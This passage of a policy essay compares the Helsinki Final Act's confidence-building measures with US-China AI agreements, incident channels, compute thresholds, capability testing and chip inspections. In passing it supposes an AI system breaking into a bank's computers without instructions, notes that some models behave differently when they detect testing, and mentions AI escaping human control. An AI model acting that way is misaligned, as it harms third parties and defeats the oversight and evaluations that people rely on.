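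Each side can therefore quote a sentence in its support, and the documents do not say what should happen when one country's choice of ally makes another feel less safe. As with the sentence on frontiers, the ambiguity did little harm while nobody had to act on it. Once Ukraine asked to join NATO, the two readings led to opposite conclusions.

The Russian reading is nevertheless weaker. The preamble describes a general condition and forbids nothing specific, whereas the right to join an alliance is explicit. If one country's sense of insecurity could cancel that right, its neighbours would have it only when that country did not object to their joining. Even if NATO had broken its promises, Principle II would rule out an invasion in response. The Russian argument supports a complaint, and perhaps a demand for limits on troops and missiles near the border, but not the seizure of territory.

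### "Yalta" or "Helsinki"

More than a thousand people from 70 countries met in Helsinki on 31 July 2025 to mark the Act's fiftieth anniversary. Finland, which had joined NATO in 2023, kept the conference outside the OSCE's formal procedures, so Russia could not block it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that Europe had to choose between Yalta and Helsinki. At Yalta, in February 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders settled much of Europe's future among themselves. To Stubb, Yalta stood for spheres of interest and the use of force, and Helsinki for sovereign states under common rules.

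The governments talked in small private groups the next day. According to Perrin de Brichambaut and Simonet, most of them wanted to drop the consensus rule for administrative matters such as the budget. Russia objected, and the rule cannot change without consensus. Yet Russia's representative reportedly wanted to keep the OSCE "by all means", which is consistent with Russia's interests, since the OSCE gives it a veto and a seat among countries that mostly oppose it. Perrin de Brichambaut and Simonet also criticise the hosts for giving nearly all the places on the public panels to Western speakers, and warn that an organisation of like-minded countries would lose its purpose.

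Writers disagree about whether the OSCE is worth saving. Lukyanov thinks Europe should accept that the old system has ended and make new agreements with new participants. Bond expects Russia and the West to need rules for managing their conflicts again one day, and thinks that if the Helsinki process has disappeared by then, they will have to invent "something very like it". Both expect a new negotiation, and they differ mainly over whether it should start from the ten principles.

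Russia proposed its own negotiation in November 2026, when its chief negotiator, Vladimir Medinsky, called for a "new, modern Yalta and Potsdam imbued with the spirit of Helsinki" during talks on Ukraine in Abu Dhabi. His proposal combined Yalta and Helsinki, which Stubb had called alternatives. Russia also still wanted Ukraine to accept permanent neutrality, although the Final Act lets each state decide whether to be neutral.

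The Abu Dhabi talks differed greatly from the 1975 conference in who took part. The participants were Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and Medinsky said that Europeans could join only "once their consciences had awakened". The American envoy Jared Kushner insisted that European governments would have to take part later. The OSCE, to which all these governments already belong, held its annual ministerial meeting in Lugano three weeks afterwards. The American, Russian, British and French foreign ministers stayed away, and Euronews' *OSCE summit seeks its new presidency amid improbable unanimity* (2026) reported on the opening day that the members still had to agree unanimously on who would lead the organisation next.

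## Could confidence-building measures work for advanced AI?

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made agreements about AI that are closer to the Final Act's promises on military exercises than to a weapons treaty. Between 2024 and 2026 they affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons, began a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. None of this limits what either country may build, just as the promises about exercises did not limit armies. Those promises worked, as far as they did, because a country could compare what its neighbour told it with what it saw, which is much harder to do with frontier AI.

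### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on AI chips. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

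That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington two months later. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the next round, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

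Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, but the White House had not yet formally confirmed this. Trump told Fox News that they had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to introduce "when we are competing with each other". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

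Bessent led the American side when the talks resumed in New York in September. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) had described them beforehand as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented them as part of trade consultations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue and the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups created there.

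The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced a further understanding, on the military use of AI.

### Where the two accounts differ

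Each government published its own list of results from September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table uses the American wording for September as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

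| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits" | "AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | AI always under human control, with no mention of the military |

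"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese list still uses "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who took the American term literally could conclude that the channel covers no existing system. The American and Chinese sentences otherwise match so closely that this difference is unlikely to cause trouble.

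Neither list defines an incident, which is a bigger gap. The Final Act's sentence on peaceful border changes could stay ambiguous for years because nobody had to apply it, but officials who run an incident channel have to decide each time something happens whether to use it. The Chinese list also mentions a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries are to conclude "as soon as possible". If an AI system caused a military accident, officials would first have to work out which channel to use.

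The accounts of Shenzhen differ in substance. Bessent said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", a much smaller promise. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably break the first rule but not the second. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on.

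Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the Chinese account in Xinhua's Korean edition (2026) records no agreement on military AI, only a general action plan for relations between the two countries. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

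The nuclear statement of 2024 is clearer, because it concerns a single decision. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on questions involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other questions about either. One likely reason is that no leader gains much by letting software decide to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, the statement probably changed little in practice. A rival also cannot check compliance, since nobody outside a command centre can tell whether an officer weighed a computer's advice or approved it without considering it.

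### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are not arms control. They do not slow innovation or change the balance of AI power between the two countries, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. She proposes judging them as confidence-building measures, by whether they reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She thinks both governments have a reason to want this because, although they are competing hard over AI, they also worry about its effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons.

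This is the right standard for the dialogue and the incident channel, so critics cannot fairly dismiss them for failing to stop an arms race. It fits the promises on human control less well. Those promises would restrict what armies do, if armies kept them, but they give a rival no new information. Lonergan wrote two weeks before Shenzhen, when the incident channel was the main result to assess.

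In 2023 the AI company OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on what such measures could look like. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), list six:

- crisis hotlines between governments
- sharing of information about incidents
- published documents that describe a model's abilities, limits and tests
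- watermarks and other ways of showing that AI produced a picture or text
- joint attempts to make models misbehave, and joint rehearsals of crises
- sharing of datasets and tests

Companies could carry out most of these measures without a treaty, and the participants expected companies to play a large part because private firms build most of the models. The United States and China have so far agreed in principle on the first two measures, and Bessent's planned exchange on testing would begin work on the last. The list has no equivalent of the central promise of 1975, to tell other governments about a large military activity before it began.

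### What could governments announce?

When a state gave notice of a military exercise, its neighbours had a harmless explanation for the troop movements they could see. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a recent simulation that lacked such an explanation. The Chinese team saw preparations for combat in what the American team thought were signals of restraint.

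The table applies the same reasoning to four events in AI development.

| Event | What a rival can see unaided | What a notice would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Data centres and their power supply, but not what the chips are doing | The size and timing of the next model |
| Public release | The model itself, once people can use it | Little except the date |
| Use of an unreleased model inside a company or agency | Almost nothing | How far ahead its developer is |
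| Serious incident | Any damage on the rival's own territory | A weakness that others might exploit |

Training runs are the obvious counterpart to military exercises, but they are hard for outsiders to verify. The same chips can train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next, so a satellite picture of a busy data centre is weak evidence of a training run. When a developer keeps its figures secret, outsiders can only estimate how much compute a model took, so Chinese officials would struggle to check an American notice about a training run if they had no other information about it.

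A notice of a training run would therefore reveal something that a rival would otherwise have missed, whereas a notice of a military exercise explains something that the rival has seen. The government that sends notice of a training run gives up a secret and may get no trust in return. Military exercises were also over within weeks, after which the notice had little value to an enemy, but a competitor who learns the scale of next year's model can change its plans.

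Public releases become known without any notice, so a promise to announce them some weeks ahead would be easy to check. The advance notice would give other governments time to prepare, for example by repairing software that the new model could attack. The promise would not cover models that a developer keeps for itself, which may be the ones a rival fears most.

Notifying other governments of AI incidents is the best candidate for a confidence-building measure. Suppose an AI system run by an American company, acting without instructions, breaks into a Chinese bank's computers. The attack comes from American servers, so Chinese officials may take it for an act of the US government. A quick message saying what happened and which connections to block would work much as the Final Act's notices of military exercises did, by explaining an event the other side can see.

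The international rule for reporting nuclear accidents is a precedent. In April 1986 the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By the end of September governments had adopted a convention under which a state must report an accident if the radiation could harm people in another country. Such a rule suits AI because it depends on effects across a border. A government can describe those effects and suggest countermeasures without revealing the design of the reactor or AI model.

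Reporting an AI accident would reveal something about the reporting country's systems. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks on AI safety offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can draw the same conclusion, which gives them a reason to say little. A report of an accident could also be false. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, so American officials might suspect that a Chinese report of a runaway system was cover for a deliberate operation.

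The channel also has to work in a crisis. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The OSCE's regular tests of its cyber contacts would be easy to copy. They cannot make a government answer, but they would at least show whether the contacts exist and know what to do.

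### The trouble with a compute threshold

If governments did agree to announce training runs, they would need a rule for which ones count. Most proposals use training compute, partly because a developer can estimate it before starting. For the usual kind of language model, the total is about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model that uses 200 billion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens takes

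6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

American rules have used a threshold about four times higher, 10²⁶. Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above that level, and California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same figure.

An agreement with that threshold would have large gaps. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. Neither DeepSeek model would have required a notice. The Final Act's troop threshold had gaps too, but an exercise just below it was at least smaller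 than those that required notice, whereas an AI model below the computing threshold can be more capable than one above it.

The gap also grows with time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut it to a third every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations when governments sign an agreement would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. To keep up, governments would have to cut the threshold to a third of its previous level every year. The troop threshold for exercises took 17 years to fall by slightly less than that, from 25,000 to 9,000.

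A country with very little compute is unlikely to lead in AI, so a compute threshold can show who is able to train frontier models. But it is a poor guide to which models other countries should worry about.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

Governments could instead promise to give notice when a model shows a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended networks by itself. Several companies already base their safeguards on such abilities. The next table compares the rules for a hypothetical year in which developers train 100 models. Ten use more than 10²⁶ operations, and 40 use between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Nine models have a dangerous ability, three in the top group and six in the middle one.

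| Rule | Notices sent | Dangerous models announced | Harmless models announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce all runs above 10²⁶ | 10 | 3 of 9 | 7 |
| Announce all runs above 10²⁵ | 50 | 9 of 9 | 41 |
| Test all models above 10²⁵ and announce those that show the ability | 10 | 8 of 9 | 2 |

If the test misses one dangerous model and wrongly flags two harmless ones, the last rule produces no more notices than the first and catches more than twice as many dangerous models. It uses compute only to select which models to test. The Stockholm negotiators similarly added a second measure in 1986, a threshold of 300 tanks, because too much had gone unreported under the troop threshold alone.

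However, the advantage depends on honest and competent testing. A developer that makes little effort to bring out a model's abilities will get a low score, and a government that wants to avoid sending notices has no reason to insist on more. Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. A developer learns the result only after training, or at best partway through, so the notice could come before release but not before training began.

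Rivals would also need to test models in roughly the same way, just as NATO and the Warsaw Pact had to agree on what counted as a division. The exchange on testing that Bessent described could therefore be more useful than the vaguer promises on human control. Governments would have to leave some material out of the exchange, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains knowledge about building one, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to fail them.

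Any list of dangerous abilities will need frequent revision. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) warns that rules based only on what the two countries can agree on today could become obsolete as the technology develops. This favors a political commitment that officials can revise every year, as European governments could revise the rules on military exercises without asking their parliaments.

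### Observers and published models

Foreign officers who watched exercises in the 1970s saw what the host chose to show them. Foreign experts invited to watch a safety test would face the same limits, and Chinese and American officials would also worry about spies. The joint crisis rehearsals on the workshop's list avoid most of this problem because participants can use a fictional AI model.

Countries can observe some of each other's AI development without an invitation. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their strongest models, so anyone with enough hardware can run these models and test them for dangerous abilities. No observer at a Soviet military exercise could do as much. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and let customers use the models over the internet, so Chinese researchers can test how those models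 behave but not examine how they work. Outsiders cannot study anything that a company in either country has decided not to release.

### Could inspectors count the chips?

An agreement that limited AI development would need stronger checks than any of these measures provide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a warning from the negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. That August they settled for a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space, which outsiders could detect, and left out underground tests, which were easier to confuse with earthquakes.

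Most proposals for AI try to make computing visible by tracking the specialised chips. Few factories can make the best ones, and a large training run needs a great many. An Nvidia H100 chip carries out roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspections could work. Governments would register each advanced chip when it left the factory. The chip would periodically store a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the records and repeat parts of the training to verify the records.

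Inspectors can detect a violation by checking a small random sample of registered chips. Suppose that a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random will find at least one of those used in the run with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. But if the 10,000 chips were never registered, the inspectors will not find any of them, however many registered chips they check.

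The main weakness of a chip register is that it could miss many chips. Companies sold very large numbers before any register existed, and smugglers have moved others across borders. China is also building its own chip industry. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, as they developed their own. A register would have to include Chinese factories from the start, so Beijing would have to admit inspectors to an industry it is trying to protect from American pressure.

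The location of a chip does not show who is using it. Chinese firms have rented computing power in data centres abroad, which the US Commerce Department restricted in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Better algorithms also make a secret data centre easier to hide, because a run that needs a third of the compute needs a third of the chips, and so a smaller data centre.

The chips must also be hard to tamper with, even in a building that the suspected cheat controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several independent checks, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Its conclusion is hopeful about the long run, but it says developers have not yet built or properly tested many of the necessary tools.

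Suspicion may be as hard to overcome as the engineering problems. In July 2025, after members of the US Congress proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", which the company denied. A device that lets Washington confirm a chip's location would look to Beijing like a way to spy on Chinese companies or switch off their computers. It would also stay in place, whereas the inspectors of 1986 took their binoculars and cameras home after two days.

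### Would small steps lead to inspections?

The Helsinki precedent gives limited support to the hope that an AI hotline would lead to inspections. The Soviet Union went from announcing a few military exercises in 1975 to admitting inspectors eleven years later, but it accepted inspection only after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. The years of notices mainly helped Western governments to have detailed proposals ready.

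The same could happen with AI. If officials exchanged incident reports for several years, they would learn which kinds of incident they had failed to define and which reports they could not check. A later leader who wanted inspections, perhaps after a serious accident, could then start from those lessons. It helps that researchers can develop tamper-resistant chips and better tests without waiting for an agreement.

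Several conditions are worse than they were in the 1980s. The CSCE's scheduled follow-up meetings continued through changes of government, but the Geneva talks on AI lapsed after one session when the US administration changed. Arms control is also in decline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It provided for on-site inspections, but Russia had refused to allow them for years. Inspecting AI also carries a risk that inspecting tanks did not, because an inspector who sees how a frontier model works may learn how to build a better one.

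Small steps can also become an excuse for going no further. A government under pressure to regulate AI can point to its dialogue with the other side, and Trump has made clear that he does not want guardrails that cost the United States its lead. The danger is greatest if the measures stay too vague to tell whether they are working. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An agreed definition of an incident and a date for the first test call would be modest results, but outsiders could tell whether the governments had achieved them.

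## What could the United States and China trade in an agreement on AI?

The AI dialogue and the incident channel require little sacrifice from either government, but an agreement that slowed or limited frontier AI would require a great deal from both. Each would therefore expect something in return, as the Soviet Union and the West did in 1975 when each accepted clauses it disliked. American and Chinese public statements suggest what each government might want. The United States could most obviously offer access to the advanced chips that its export controls keep from China, but this would be hard because those chips are a main source of the American lead.

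### What Washington wants

The Trump administration wants above all to stay ahead. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, quotes its stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on the oversight of AI companies. He explained that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that, as the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) records in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

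Washington also fears what criminals and terrorists could do with powerful models. Scott Bessent described the "ultimate threat" as someone using biological data to produce something "10 times worse than Covid". He has also named runaway AI as a danger, according to the Townhall opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

The third American aim is to avoid outside constraints. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, Bessent had ruled out a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

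But the administration has restrained American companies when it thought the danger was great enough. It used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of another model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, gives these examples in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They suggest that American officials object less to restraint itself than to accepting restraints that China might not accept too.

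### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials complain that American export controls are an attempt to hold their country back. China cannot make the most advanced chips cheaply or in large numbers, because it cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. But Beijing does not want to depend on American chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the government has signalled that customers must keep using chips from the Chinese company Huawei, with foreign ones filling the gaps. If Huawei's chips improve, Beijing will value access to American ones less, so Washington will have less to offer in an agreement.

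Beijing also wants to help write the rules. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and spoke at the launch of a World AI Cooperation Organization that China had promoted. China has made downloadable models central to its AI strategy, so a rule against publishing dangerous models would affect its companies more than their American rivals.

China's third concern is that the United States will use safety as a pretext to contain it. Around the beginning of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post setting two conditions for talks. Negotiators would have to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and Washington would have to prove that any rules bound its own companies, including by letting third parties audit them. Many observers thought the post signaled the government's position. Some people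 in China go further and suspect that requests for safety data are a trick to obtain Chinese technology, according to *MAD problem*, an article on AI and arms control.

The two governments do share one fear, that an AI system could escape human control. The Center for American Progress argues that such a system could cause enough chaos to threaten Communist Party rule, and that Beijing probably thinks it is most likely to come from an American company in a hurry. That is a guess about Chinese thinking, but it fits Xi's repeated calls to keep AI under human control. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Xi offered to work with Trump to prevent the misuse of AI.

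### The chip rule of November 2026

A new American rule on chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls by renting computing power in other countries.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750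 of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 750 chips would take about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model on the scale of 2024 abroad without reaching the threshold, but it would need far more chips to train a frontier model.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers will divert them. Many American companies in those countries are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

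The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The Treasury, which Bessent heads, therefore controls the restriction that Beijing most resents and also leads the AI dialogue. This would make it easier to loosen the restriction in exchange for progress in the dialogue. Congress could remove that option by writing the controls into law, much as its 1974 law on Soviet trade left American diplomats with less to offer in Basket II.

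So far Washington has relaxed chip controls without asking China for any commitment on AI. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). That December it approved sales of the more capable H200 chip. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return.

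### Possible exchanges

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, suggests safety agreements that would put "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings quotes his proposal and disputes it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want Washington to use the threat of throttling to get China to agree to pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development. Ferguson wants the two countries to stop the spread of models as dangerous as Mythos, which found serious flaws in software that much of the world relies on.

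The table adds exchanges that follow from the two governments' stated aims. Those marked "inference" are not proposals by either government or by the writers named here.

| The United States would | China would | Origin | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept modest limits on its AI | Accept some limits on its AI | McGuire, in Brookings | China may see unequal terms |
| Hold back from throttling and slow its own frontier development | Slow its frontier development too | Goldstein and Salib | Each must be able to see that the other has slowed |
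| Keep the most dangerous models from the public | Do the same, including with downloadable models | Ferguson | Openness is central to China's AI strategy |
| Publish its research on controlling AI | Publish its own | Center for American Progress | Some of this research may also make models more capable |
| Let independent auditors examine its companies | Test its models for dangerous abilities before release | Inference from the CCTV post | American companies would fear leaks |
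| License remote computing for Chinese companies | Let data centres report large training runs | Inference | Beijing may see the reports as spying |
| Give China a share in writing technical standards | Act against companies that copy American models | Inference | Trump opposes global rules |

The best concessions are easy for one side to make and valuable to the other, as the declaration on frontiers was in 1975. Independent audits of frontier models come close, because an Illinois law will require them from January 2028 and American companies may therefore have to accept them whatever Beijing wants. However, the White House has asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

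Research on controlling AI is unusual because a country could benefit from sharing it without getting anything in return. Even if Chinese companies published none of their methods, Chinese developers could use those published by American companies, which would make an accident in China less likely.

Licences for remote computing have an advantage over chip sales because Washington could end access to a data centre abroad within days if Chinese companies stopped reporting how they used it. It could not take back chips it had already sold. Renewing access only while the reports kept coming would avoid the West's problem in 1975, when Moscow received most of its gain first. But the reports would cover only what Chinese companies did abroad.

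Governments could also widen the package beyond AI. Earlier summits produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade and a truce that lasts until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant interviewed by Ng, suggests starting with something easier than AI, such as farm trade, to build trust. That could well improve relations, but it is the opposite of linkage. A government that wants to use a soybean deal to get an AI agreement has to withhold the deal until the AI text is ready.

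### Is there anything like a border to recognise?

The American lead in AI is the closest equivalent to the European frontiers of 1975. Anthropic has urged US policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

A lead in AI is also harder to preserve than a border. A border stays where it is if both armies stay at home, but the gap between American and Chinese companies changes from month to month as they carry on working. An agreement to preserve that gap would have to slow down whichever side was moving faster. Recognising the American lead would therefore limit China's future development, whereas recognising the borders of 1945 mostly meant accepting what already existed.

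The two governments might find it easier to recognise that both will have very powerful AI, and to promise that neither will use sabotage or force to prevent this. This promise is an inference, not an existing proposal. Ferguson thinks Xi could reasonably fear that the United States will act before China catches up, and the promise would address that fear. It could fit into the action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" that the two sides agreed to draw up in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The drafters of 1975 left the future of Germany vague, but the drafters of this promise would have to say whether chip controls broke it, because American officials decide on chip licences all the time.

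Taiwan is a more literal parallel, since its factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson warns that China could try to gain control of the factories without an invasion, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. A promise not to change Taiwan's status would resemble the Helsinki principle on frontiers, but Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would not treat the strait as a frontier.

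### Does an agreement need equals?

Ferguson points out that Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up with the United States. He argues that China, by contrast, needs to negotiate now "precisely because it is behind", since an American government with much better AI might be tempted to attack first.

Others think a deal is more likely between equals. A Lawfare article written after DeepSeek's breakthrough argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race becomes, because cooperation could let both countries reach transformative AI at about the same time and so preserve the balance of power. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a party that has better technology. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on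 China in the nineteenth century have made officials wary of deals that could lock China into a lower rank. The Cold War is not a reassuring precedent for them either. The Townhall column describes a meeting in Beijing at which its author mentioned the long American and Soviet effort to coordinate on nuclear weapons, and a Chinese participant replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

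History suggests that parity helps but is not essential. A weaker power may accept an agreement if the terms leave it free to catch up. The Soviet Union signed the partial test ban of 1963 although the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons. The ban applied equally to both and let both go on testing underground, so the Soviet Union could still catch up. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, fixed Japan in a lower rank by allowing it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

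Each side's expectations may matter more than the present gap. If Chinese leaders think they will fall further behind, a freeze protects them, and if they think they are catching up, they will prefer to wait. American leaders have the opposite incentives. Both would want a freeze only if each was pessimistic about its own chances, or if both feared an accident more than losing.

Being behind also gives China reasons to invest more in its own chip industry or, as Ferguson warns, to move against Taiwan instead of negotiating. Bargaining protects a weaker country only if it trusts the stronger one to keep its word, and Ferguson describes the American posture on AI as antagonistic. His best argument for American restraint, which applies whichever country is ahead, is that the US government now spends more on interest than on defence and so cannot easily afford an unlimited arms race.

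### Is there time?

The Helsinki negotiations took a little over 32 months, from the first talks at Dipoli to the signing of the Final Act. The research group METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months for 32 months, as long as the Helsinki negotiations took, it would grow about 470-fold. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, so the figure would rise to about six years of full-time work. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and the trend could slow or speed up. The next table shows how much the result depends on the pace.

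| Length of talks | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth at half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 32 months | 470-fold | 22-fold |

Even if AI advanced at half the pace, talks as long as the CSCE's would end with AI systems quite unlike those the negotiators had started to discuss. If the talks began in December 2026, they would also outlast Trump's term by seven months, ending in August 2029.

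Signing in stages would be faster, and the two governments have in effect begun to do this. But it weakens linkage, because a government that gets what it wants in the first stage has less reason to agree to the second.

The Center for American Progress says time is the commodity in shortest supply, and wants the two governments to discuss pacing partly to create more of it. But an agreement to slow down is one of the hardest to reach. The governments could perhaps start with a short slowdown that ends on a fixed date unless both renew it, which would limit the harm to either side if the other cheated.

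### The argument that restraint is rational

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show which premises such a conclusion needs.

Suppose that each country either restrains its AI development or races. The numbers below are invented and show how well the United States does; China's are the same with the roles reversed. The last column assumes that if either country races, there is a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that would lower each country's result by 20, which reduces the average result by 2.

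| | No shared danger | 10 per cent risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 2 |
| Only China races | 0 | −2 |
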